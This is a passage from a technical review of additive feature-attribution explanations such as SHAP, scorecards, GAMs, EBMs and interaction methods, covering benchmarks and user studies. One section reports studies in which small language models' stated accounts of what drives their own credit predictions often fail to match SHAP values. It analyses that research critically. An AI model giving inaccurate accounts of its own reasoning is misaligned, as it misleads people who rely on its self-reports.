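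iBreakDown can also miss interactions. Suppose a model returns 1 only when two independent coins are both present, as they are in the explained case. If each coin is present 90% of the time, each has an effect of 0.09 on its own and their interaction is 0.01, so iBreakDown doesn't report the interaction. If each is present 10% of the time, the individual effects are still 0.09 but the interaction is 0.81. The function is the same in both cases, and removing either coin would lower the output from 1 to 0.

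Other results in the benchmark are more convincing. iBreakDown reported more interactions for deeper trees, as one would expect. On an artificial dataset that the additive model predicted less well, it found no interactions in that model, but found some in 18 of 50 explanations for trees of depth 2, in all 50 for trees of depth 3, and in all 50 for the forest. On a dataset about credit applicants, it found none in the additive model and some in 44 of 150 explanations (29%) of the other three models. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that interactions often affect individual predictions, but it doesn't measure how wrong additive points would have been.

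### Removing parts of a prompt

More recent work measures the size of the error, mainly for language models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a review sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give positive points to "never" and to "fails" separately, although the praise depends on the two words together.

Researchers compare explanations by replacing random parts of a text with a placeholder, running the model on the result, and checking how well each explanation predicts the output. They report R², the share of the variance in the output, across many such replacements, that the explanation accounts for.

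SPEX looks for interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs. It writes the output as a sum of terms, each of which depends on whether the number of missing inputs in some set is odd or even. The terms for single inputs form an additive explanation, and the rest are interactions. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million sets of up to five, too many to test individually. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line, to choose which inputs to remove and then to decode which sets have large terms.

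Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. One of these datasets, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several articles. For the question-answering datasets, the output was how readily the model would still produce its original answer. Across 10,000 random removals from each text, SPEX predicted the output up to about 20% better than additive methods on long inputs.

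This accuracy takes about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words interacts, its smaller subgroups usually do too. When one input was dropped from the strongest interactions that SPEX found in reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs when inputs are removed, then extracts the interactions from the trees. The trees did poorly in simulations where large interactions occurred without the smaller ones.

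The additive method in this comparison was a lasso regression on the same removals. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso on average across four datasets. With more runs, the lasso's R² stopped improving while ProxySPEX's continued to rise, which suggests that the additive form limited the lasso. With few runs, however, the original SPEX, which also allows for interactions, was no better than the lasso because it couldn't identify the interactions reliably.

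Butler and colleagues also used the explanations to choose which inputs to remove. Removing the inputs chosen with ProxySPEX changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen with the lasso. They then treated 96 attention heads (the units of a language model that carry out attention) as inputs, and used each method to decide which heads to keep. They fitted the explanations to the model's accuracy on 120 history questions and tested the reduced models on 111 others, where the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy. These results are useful because someone who acts on an explanation needs it to predict the effects of several changes at once.

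Interactions can also make an error easier to understand. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative points to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination leads the model to respond as it would to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one puzzle, and they didn't test the suggestion with other wordings.

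SPEX also agreed better than other interaction methods with the sentences that people marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. That result concerns plausibility, since a model may not find the answer the way people do. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the human markings are a flat list, so they can't confirm which combinations matter. It also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a few datasets.

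### What random removals measure

On this measure, SHAP did much worse than the lasso. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's R² was below 0, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate. This can happen even if the Shapley values are exact. Suppose a text has three words and the model returns 1 if all of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3. The table compares the predictions from adding these values with those from the additive fit that has the highest R².

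| Words kept | Number of combinations | Output | Shapley prediction | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The Shapley values have an R² of −0.90, compared with 0.43 for the best fit. Yet they match the model's output exactly on the full text, where the best fit is off by half. The results differ because Shapley values must match the output on the full and empty texts and give extra weight to combinations near those two, while random removals treat all combinations equally, as does the lasso when it chooses its points. The negative R² therefore shows that Shapley values are unsuitable for predicting what happens when half the text is removed, but not that the software calculated them incorrectly.

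If all combinations of words in a 256-word text are weighted equally, each word has an even chance of removal, and between 112 and 144 words remain about 95% of the time. Only one or two words are almost never removed, so R² is a poor measure of how well an explanation predicts the effects of small changes to the original text. Leemann and colleagues came closer to testing such changes when they evaluated SLALOM by removing at most ten tokens.

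A review with half its words missing is also unlike anything people write, and the model may react to the placeholders themselves. An explanation that predicts these reactions well is faithful to the model on damaged text, but the interactions it identifies may not matter on ordinary text. Carmichael and Scheirer object similarly that removal tests check for desirable properties without guaranteeing that an explanation matches the model's exact behaviour. For a language model, though, there is no known formula to check the explanation against instead. Replacing words with realistic alternatives would make the texts more natural, but it would test a different claim, about the effect of changing a word rather than removing it.

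### How often the points fail, and by how much

The reported gains put a lower limit on the error of additive explanations of long prompts. Since R² can't exceed 1, a 15% gain over the lasso means the lasso's R² was at most 0.87, and a 25% gain means it was at most 0.80. So the lasso left at least 13% to 20% of the variation in the output unexplained, and more if the explanations with interactions were imperfect. If the gains are in percentage points, the minimum is 15% to 25%. The gains are averages over texts, so they don't show how many texts had a good additive explanation and how many had a very poor one.

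For models of tabular data, the benchmark by Gosiewska and Biecek comes closest to measuring how often additive explanations fail. Among explanations of non-additive models, 44% contained an interaction larger than the separate effects of its inputs. This isn't a failure rate, because the method detects some interactions that don't exist and misses others, and because points can give the right total, or even the right ranking, when an interaction is present.

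On models with few interactions, the error depended more on the choice of explanation method than on the explanation being additive. For the same GAM of credit risk, SHAP's average error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949, although both describe the prediction with one number per input. Part of that gap may arise because the two methods measure contributions from different zero points. A lender whose model is nearly additive can remove this uncertainty by reporting the model's own terms.

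## Why unfaithful points can still convince readers

People who receive points for a prediction can seldom compare them with the terms in the model, so they can only judge whether the points look plausible. Points can look plausible even when they are wrong about the model.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in census data from 1994 and trained models on it to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Eleven data scientists at a technology company then explored the data and a model using charts. Six saw the shape functions and points of a GAM, and five saw SHAP values for a boosted tree ensemble with almost the same accuracy.

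Only four of the eleven participants questioned the jump at 38. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, which can make each look less important than education is. Yet the eleven rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One wasn't sure why age 38 had such a strong effect, but accepted it because the chart showed it clearly. The chart showed the jump faithfully, since it was in the model, but these readers mistook a correct description of the model for a fact about incomes.

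A survey tested how 197 data scientists respond to unfaithful points. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the inputs with the smallest contributions appeared most important. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how reasonable they found the explanations, how ready for use they thought the model was, or how often they voiced suspicions. Overall, about two thirds rated the model as ready. The group with the scrambled charts did find the model itself less reasonable. They apparently sensed a problem but blamed the model, although only the labels differed between the groups.

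Few participants knew what the points measured. When Kaur and colleagues asked them to describe the axis that shows the points for a single prediction, 5.6% did so accurately and 16.4% partly. Another 23.4% only repeated its title, and 54.6% misunderstood it. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately, and those who read them accurately were less willing to deploy the model. Like most loan applicants, participants had no way to run the model, so they could check the points only against what they already believed about income.

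Readers also depend on whoever produces the chart, because a model's provider can influence the points calculated after a prediction. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), for example, examines simple data-preparation choices that can change them.

### Points read as the effect of a change

Readers commonly mistake points for advice on what to change. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants often read the ranking of inputs correctly, but four of them also thought the sign and size of an input's points showed which way to change it. One assumed that three inputs with negative contributions must have low values and should therefore be raised. On the worked card, the applicant with 531 points has −26 for utilisation because it is high and −20 for the credit file because it is short. The same reasoning would lead a reader to advise this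 applicant to use even more credit.

Other formats led to other mistakes. When participants saw the smallest change that would alter the outcome, seven of them assumed that the changed inputs had mattered most to the original prediction. When they saw curves of how the prediction responds to each input, all of them tried to rank the inputs by the slopes or shapes. People seem to use whatever explanation they have to answer the question they care about, even if the explanation answers a different one.

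Researchers make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by that input's points. This is false even on a scorecard, where changing an input within a range has no effect. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a similar example of a hypothetical doctor whose intuitive readings of SHAP values depend on assumptions that a complex model may not meet.

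*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested how much SHAP values help predict the effect of changing a model's inputs. It altered the most influential inputs of a boosted tree model that makes weekly forecasts, then reran the model. A judge, apparently a language model, saw the original inputs and SHAP values and predicted whether the output would rise, fall or stay within 5%. The judge was right in 53.3% of 120 attempts. Always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, because the output rose in 28 of the 60 test cases, and random guessing would have scored about 33%. Compared with always answering "higher", the SHAP values helped very little, if at all. Adding a written explanation raised the judge's score to 57.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

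### Catching the mistakes of a visible model

If readers can see the whole model, the points they use are faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people gain from this in four online experiments with 3,800 participants. The task was to estimate the prices of apartments in New York with the help of an additive model. In its shortest version, the model was

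price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula, some saw a version with eight inputs, and others saw only the predictions of one of the two models. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed in the main comparisons.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But they didn't follow those predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

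The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. A sum of single-input terms can't represent how a bathroom's value depends on the number of bedrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this inflated prediction less than people who didn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

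Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and showing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned when people saw the model first, but a message pointing out the unusual combination essentially removed it. Too much detail may also explain why the visible eight-input model had the worst results in the first two experiments, including when participants guessed what the model would predict.

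These experiments show that readers can see correct points and still miss cases where the model is wrong. They don't show that people believe false points, since every coefficient was correct. The evidence on mistakes comes from members of the public judging a few unusual apartments, mostly invented ones with no true price. A professional valuer might well have noticed the third bathroom without a warning.

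### Language models that describe their own predictions

A language model can make a prediction from a list of inputs and also generate statements about which inputs raise or lower that prediction. These statements are usually fluent and often match common sense, so they are likely to seem plausible. Two papers by overlapping teams compared such statements with SHAP values.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 LendingClub loans with 21 inputs each. Without giving any solved examples, they asked three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for the probability that a borrower would repay. The models' AUCs were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.61, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees trained on the data. In a separate prompt, they named one input at a time and asked whether it would affect the application positively,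 negatively or not at all. They also computed SHAP values for 250 loans by replacing inputs and running the language models again.

The paper compares the models' answers with the SHAP values for only two inputs and gives no overall agreement rate. All three models gave a negative effect for the debt-to-income ratio. The SHAP values agreed for two of the models, but Gemma's were positive at high ratios. For the loan's sub-grade, a finely divided credit rating, the answers and SHAP values agreed for all three models. The abstract's claim that the explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP values is therefore stronger than the paper's evidence, since five of the six comparisons broadly matched.

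AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, made a larger comparison, with four language models and three tasks: predicting whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay loans, and whether financial workers in Hong Kong would let their licences expire. For each numerical input, they calculated the correlation between its value and its SHAP value across 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. They then checked whether the language model had described the input's effect in the same way. Random answers would match a third of the time.

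| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence expiry | Average | Average without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 of 20 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 15 | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 15 | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 20 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 of 20 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 29.4% | 25.0% |

The first four columns of results come from a prompt that also asked for a brief reason. These answers matched the SHAP values for 78 of 188 inputs, or 41%. Asking for reasons raised every model's average but lowered the number of matches in four of the twelve model-task combinations. Only Gemma was clearly better than chance. Mismatches were also common among the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, where one would expect a model's account of itself to be most accurate.

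AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suggest that the language models respond to the names of the inputs, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than to how they use the numbers. Replacing the names with neutral labels could test this. All the models in both papers have only three to nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger ones now in use.

### What a conflict with SHAP values shows

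If a language model's explanation of a prediction disagrees with the SHAP values, one or both may be wrong about the model, but the comparison doesn't show which. They can also disagree when both are correct. SHAP values are a disputed standard because they divide the effects of interactions among the inputs and depend on the chosen reference.

Suppose a language model behaves like the earlier credit model, in which heavy credit use lowers the log-odds by 0.9 for borrowers with a short credit file and has no effect for those with a long one. An applicant with heavy use and a long file gets log-odds of 2.0, and the reference customer, with light use and a short file, gets 1.3. Switching from light to heavy use lowers the log-odds by 0.9 if it happens before the switch to a long file and by nothing if it happens after. The Shapley value for credit use is the average of these two effects, −0.45.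 If the language model's explanation is that credit use made no difference for this applicant, an evaluator using SHAP would mark it as false, even though the applicant would still get 2.0 with light use.

The December 2025 comparison used correlation to turn SHAP values into "positive", "negative" and "neutral" labels, which causes further problems. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of an effect, so an input with a tiny but steady effect counts as positive or negative, even if "neutral" would be a fair description. An input that lowers the output at both ends of its range may count as neutral. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues also acknowledge that the SHAP values could change with the settings. To save time, they used only five reference points and four orders of switching the inputs.

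The prompt was also ambiguous. Its question was about an input's impact on the classification task and didn't mention a particular company or the language model's own prediction. "Positive" could mean a higher chance of bankruptcy, which was the meaning used in the evaluation, but it could also mean good for the company or useful for the task. A sensible answer about companies in general might therefore be scored as a mistake about the language model's own prediction.

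Changing the input directly would avoid much of this. For a loan application, an evaluator could ask the language model how its estimate would change if the debt-to-income ratio were 15% instead of 35%. The evaluator would then change only that entry and compare the model's probabilities before and after. This tests a specific claim about one case without relying on SHAP, and the same test could be applied to SHAP values. Because the order and wording of the entries can affect a language model's output, the evaluator should repeat the test with several versions of the prompt. The result still covers only the changes tried, some of which may produce applications unlike any real one.

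A conflict with SHAP values would be stronger evidence against the language model's statements if its probabilities passed Enouen and Liu's check, which tests whether a GAM could easily reproduce them.

### How simple points can help

Arguably, an incomplete explanation can still be useful, and a short list of points may help people more than an exact account they can't follow. The experiments with apartment prices partly support this. People predicted the model's output best when they saw a formula with two inputs, which matters for rules that someone has to apply by hand. The researchers also saw that the formula added a lot to the price for each bathroom, and they used this to invent apartments for which the model would fail.

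In the survey of data scientists, those who used the GAM read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the labels were scrambled. The two groups saw different models and chart designs, so the additive form may not explain these differences. In interviews for Hohman, Head and colleagues' *Gamut* (2019), professional data scientists said they often had to balance simplicity against completeness when explaining a model. Some asked to use the researchers' tool for additive models in their own work, which shows that they liked it, but not that it improved their decisions.

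All of this evidence comes from additive models, whose points accurately describe the model. The evidence that SHAP values help readers is weaker. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, participants' opinions of a SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative", and two thought it could mislead. Some still thought the chart could help even customers who didn't fully understand it to contest a decision, by showing them where to inquire further. For that purpose, the exact size of the points matters less than whether the list includes the inputs that affected the decision. If it leaves out a wrongly recorded late payment, the customer may spend time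 checking entries that made no difference.

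## Explanations that add interactions or separate cards

In the credit example, heavy use lowers the log-odds by 0.9 for borrowers with a short credit file and has no effect for the rest. No single column of points can describe this for everyone, so an accurate explanation needs more than one column alone. Developers can add the missing information in several ways, all of which give the reader more to look at or harder arithmetic.

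### Tables for pairs of inputs

The most direct remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs to a GAM:

ln(p/(1−p)) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Researchers call this model a GA2M. A widely used version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its terms from small boosted trees. In the credit example, the terms are a constant of 2.0, an effect of −0.7 for a short file, and a two-by-two table with −0.9 for heavy use with a short file and 0 elsewhere. They reproduce all four scores exactly. When both inputs are continuous, the pair term is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap.

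A model with twenty inputs has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so developers have to select a few interactions to include. The GA2M algorithm first fits the single-input terms, so that they account for as much of the prediction as possible. It then ranks the pairs by how much each would reduce the remaining error and adds the best ones.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose taking the interactions from a stronger model. Their method, TabDistill, starts with TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables so that it can make predictions on new ones. TabDistill then uses SPEX, a method previously used to find interactions among words, to explain the network's prediction for each row of the data. The interactions of up to three inputs that SPEX finds most often become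 terms in an EBM.

Jia and colleagues compared nine ways of selecting interactions on 79 small datasets. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 for regression, where the target is a number, and 3.1 for classification. FAST, the standard method for ranking pairs, averaged 4.6 and 3.8. Average ranks don't show how much the accuracy improved. The selection depended on the sample size. With samples of 100 instead of 500, about 40% of the eight selected interactions changed for both methods. With samples of 300, 12% changed for TabDistill, compared with 41% for FAST.

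A lender can report a pair term exactly by giving it its own line, such as −26 points for heavy credit use combined with a short credit file. This gets harder as the number of pairs grows. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), EBMs with pair terms had an average of about 15 pairs across 24 datasets. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had its own curve and appeared in seven surfaces, so a reader has to combine all eight to see the hour's effect.

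### One function, several sets of main effects

The credit example has more than one correct pair table. A developer could subtract 0.9 from every heavy user's score and add 0.9 back in the pair table for those with a long file. All four scores would stay the same, but someone who reads only the main effects would conclude that heavy use always counts against a borrower.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this freedom with a procedure called purification, which makes every row and column of a pair table average zero over the data without changing the model's predictions. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the main effect of the matching input value. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. If the model has interactions among more than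 two inputs, the algorithm starts with those that involve the most inputs and works down to pairs.

The product of two inputs shows why a rule is necessary. For any numbers α and β,

xy = (x − α)(y − β) + βx + αy − αβ

If α and β are both 0, the function is a pure interaction. If both are 1/2, each input also has a main effect with a slope of 1/2. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, purification sets both to 1/2, the average of each input, and the main effects account for six sevenths of the variance. If the inputs are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, purification sets both to 0, and there are no main effects.

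Purified main effects therefore depend on both the function and the data. In the credit example, if use and file age are independent, the purified difference between heavy and light use is −0.9 times the share of borrowers with short files. This is −0.45 if the share is half and −0.18 if it is a fifth, although the true effect for any borrower is either −0.9 or 0. Measuring from a fixed reference, such as light use and a long file, also makes the terms unique. It gives the original terms, 0, −0.7 and −0.9, which are probably easier for an applicant to use.

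Lengerich and colleagues applied purification to models that predict which intensive care patients will die in hospital. In a GA2M, the curve for age hardly changed. But blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was part of many interactions, and its curve changed considerably, even though the algorithm had fitted the main effects first. A doctor looking only at the original curve would have missed the part of the effect that was in the pair tables. The purified curve also depended on which input distribution the researchers assumed, for example at values near 50.

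The changes can be larger in models that don't give priority to main effects. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two levels of splits on California house prices. Before purification, the table for latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this pattern. It sometimes made the main effects more jagged, because it moved noise into them from the pair tables, where the noise had been harder to see.

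### Interaction points for any model

If a model has no readable terms, one can calculate points for pairs of inputs after training, as with n-Shapley values. But Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that the four axioms behind Shapley values no longer determine a unique answer once pairs also get points, so each method needs a further rule.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes averaging over random orders of the inputs, as Shapley values do. When the index assigns points to single inputs and pairs, each single input gets the effect of switching it on alone from the reference. For each pair, the index applies the four-value test with the inputs that come before both members already switched on, then averages the results over all orders. Faith-Shap instead extends the regression that produces Shapley values to fit points for pairs as well as single inputs.

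For the earlier model, which returns 1 if all three inputs are present and 0 otherwise, both methods give each input its Shapley value of 1/3 at order one, which allows only single inputs. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each input and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to each input and 1/2 to each pair, the same as n-Shapley values. The table shows the scores a reader would predict by adding up these points.

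| Inputs present | Model | Order one | Shapley-Taylor, order two | Faith-Shap, order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors over all combinations add up to 5/3 for order one, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap fits the combinations best overall, but it gives single inputs misleading negative points, while Shapley-Taylor gives the correct effect of each input alone.

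Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor leaves out too much of the model's behaviour. In one of their examples, a person working alone produces nothing, and a larger team produces one unit per member minus 0.2 for every pair of members. A team of 11 also produces nothing, because the deductions for its 55 pairs cancel its 11 units. Shapley values are zero for everyone, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, although a team of five produces three units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, which predicts about 2.9 units for the team of five. However, it also predicts 0.95 units for one person working alone, while Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts zero.

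For 20 inputs, an explanation of a single case against a single reference contains 210 numbers at order two and 1,350 at order three.

### A separate card for each group

Lenders can also avoid pair terms by using separate scorecards for different groups, such as new and established borrowers. Splitting the credit example by file age produces two cards, shown here in log-odds.

| Entry | Card for long files | Card for short files |
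|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Light use | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy use | 0 | −0.9 |

Neither card contains an interaction, and each is exact for its own borrowers. However, file age no longer has points because it only determines which card applies. An applicant with heavy use and a short file sees −0.9 for heavy use and nothing for the file, yet a long file would raise the score by 1.6, compared with 0.9 for light use. The explanation therefore omits the input that lowered the score most, unless the lender also explains the choice of card.

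Separate cards also need more data. Halving the numbers of good borrowers and defaulters in a range raises the standard error of its weight of evidence by about 40%. If five inputs each split the borrowers into two groups, there are 32 cards to fit and read.

Regionally additive models apply the same idea to curves, using different ones for different regions of the data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* develops a version called CALM, which chooses the regions for each input separately, so that an input without interactions keeps a single curve. CALM first trains an unrestricted model. For each input, it then searches for conditions on the other inputs that make the input's effect in that model more uniform. It keeps the most useful conditions and fits the final curves to the data. By default, each input has at most four curves.

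In the bicycle data, a CALM with one condition per input has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on any working day. These figures are exact, but some changes are harder to read. The curves for temperature and year switch between 6 and 7 am, so crossing that boundary also adds between 36 and 334 rentals that don't appear on the hour's curve. The charts mark such boundaries with dotted lines.

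An exact explanation of a simpler model can still miss real differences in the data. The paper's GA2M predicts rentals more accurately than this CALM. In the GA2M, moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 in most cases, depending on the other inputs. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between days, which the CALM's single figure of 353 does not show.

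Tests on artificial data show which interactions each form can represent. The table gives the R² on new cases for two of them.

| Interaction | GAM | GA2M | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input's curve depends on the signs of two others | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Two inputs interact smoothly | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

By using conditions on two inputs, CALM can express a three-way interaction, which a GA2M can't. But it can only approximate a smooth interaction, by dividing one of the inputs into ranges as a scorecard does.

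In one study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour using CALM's curves and 34% using a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. The researchers didn't balance the order in which participants saw the two formats, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

### A scorecard with a learned correction

A lender who wants to keep a familiar card can add a second model that corrects its mistakes. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, train boosted trees to predict the difference between the actual outcome and the card's probability. The final prediction, before a last recalibration, is

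final probability = card's probability + weight × predicted difference

The weight is largest when the card's probability is near 50%. The card's points explain the first part exactly and the correction not at all, so the reader needs to know how large the correction is. Kanziga and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

ρ = card's probability / (card's probability + size of the correction)

They call cases with a ratio below 0.7 "ML-driven". These made up 65.1% of the test cases in data on Taiwanese credit card holders and 59.4% in an East African survey used to predict who has a bank account. Only about 6% of cases in each dataset had a ratio of at least 0.9.

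The ratio is a poor measure of how much the card explains, so these figures don't establish that it explains little for most people. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on which outcome the model predicts. If the card predicts a 5% risk of default and the correction adds three percentage points, the ratio is 0.05/0.08, or 0.63, and the case counts as ML-driven. If the lender had modelled repayment instead, the card would predict 95% and the correction would subtract three points. The ratio would be 0.95/0.98, or 0.97, and the same borrower would count as fully interpretable.

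They also fitted the card as if both outcomes were equally common, which inflates the predicted probability of the rarer one. Some of the correction probably just undoes this inflation. In the survey data, rescaling the card's probabilities removed most of their error without any boosted trees. But the correction also improved the ranking of cases, raising the AUC from 0.719 to 0.776 on the Taiwanese data and from 0.854 to 0.869 on the survey data.

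An applicant may care more about whether the correction changed the decision. If the card puts the risk of default at 22%, the final figure is 28% and the lender refuses anyone above 25%, then the card's points explain a score that would have passed, and the correction put the applicant over the limit. Kanziga and colleagues explain corrections with SHAP values, which bring back the problems of dividing interactions among inputs. An input such as age can then have two entries, one from the card and one from the correction. Incomplete explanations were also more common among rural respondents in the survey, 66% of whom had a ratio below 0.7, compared with 48% of urban respondents.

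### Products instead of sums

Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, propose multiplying single-input functions instead of adding them. Their model, Tensor Separation Learning, is a sum of stages, each of which is one product minus another:

stage = λ₊ × g₁(x₁) × g₂(x₂) × … − λ₋ × h₁(x₁) × h₂(x₂) × …

The λ's are positive constants, and all the functions g and h are positive. In the credit example, the score is 2.0 minus a product of two factors. The factor for file age is 1 for a short file and 0 for a long one, and the factor for use is 0.7 for light use and 1.6 for heavy use. These factors give all four scores. Since factors must be positive, the method would approximate the 0 with a very small number.

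When a model multiplies functions of different inputs, a curve for one input can show its role in the interaction. Liu and Hiabu use the example x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃), where 1 + x₃ averages zero. The average prediction is therefore zero for any value of x₁, so an ordinary partial dependence plot for x₁ is flat, although x₁ often has a large effect. In a separable model, each product's partial dependence curve for an input has the same shape as that input's factor, so together the curves describe the fitted model up to a constant for each product.

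The reader can no longer simply add up contributions, because the effect of a factor of 1.6 on the score depends on all the other factors in the product. The factors also aren't unique. Different sets can fit the data equally well, a problem similar to concurvity in GAMs, and Liu and Hiabu warn against treating the factors as facts about the data. Products can also introduce errors. In Liu and Hiabu's model of California house prices, the first stage had peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. It therefore predicted prices that were too high where these bands crossed in the desert, and the second stage had to correct them.

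Of the interpretable models tested on 27 regression datasets, the new model was the most accurate on 5, the EBM on another 5, and an older separable method on 13. The new model did especially well on social mobility data, with a typical error of 9.5, compared with 20.2 for the EBM and 17.7 for the best unrestricted model. Earlier research had found these data to be additive on a logarithmic scale, so a GAM for the logarithm of the target might have done as well, and its terms would still add up.

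### The accuracy cost of additive models

A common argument for interpretable models is that they give up too little accuracy to justify a black box. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a large comparison of an EBM with nine other models, supports this argument. In one of its main tests, the EBM scored 0.8430, and TabICL, another network pretrained for tabular data, scored highest at 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

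The EBM's predictions had a correlation of at least 0.986 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained networks. Choosing the EBM would barely reduce overall accuracy, but it could change the predictions for individual patients.

CALM's results on 24 test datasets were more mixed. XGBoost, a standard method for boosted trees, was more accurate than a plain GAM on 5 of the 10 classification datasets and 12 of the 14 regression datasets. On those datasets, CALM closed a median of 31% of the gap between the GAM and XGBoost in classification and 37% in regression. CALM was never clearly worse than the GAM. Compared with an EBM with pair terms, CALM was clearly better on one dataset, clearly worse on 11, and about equal on the other 12.

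Adding pair terms often makes additive models nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones. Jia and colleagues ranked six models by average absolute error on a collection of small regression datasets. An EBM with four interactions from TabDistill had an average rank of 2.3, better than XGBoost at 3.3 but worse than TabPFN at 1.6.

Averages can hide large gaps on particular tasks. The table compares the typical errors that Liu and Hiabu report for the EBM and the best of three unrestricted tree ensembles.

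| Data | EBM | Best tree ensemble | Ensemble's error relative to the EBM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish toxicity | 0.947 | 0.980 | 3% higher |
| Abalone | 2.20 | 2.18 | 1% lower |
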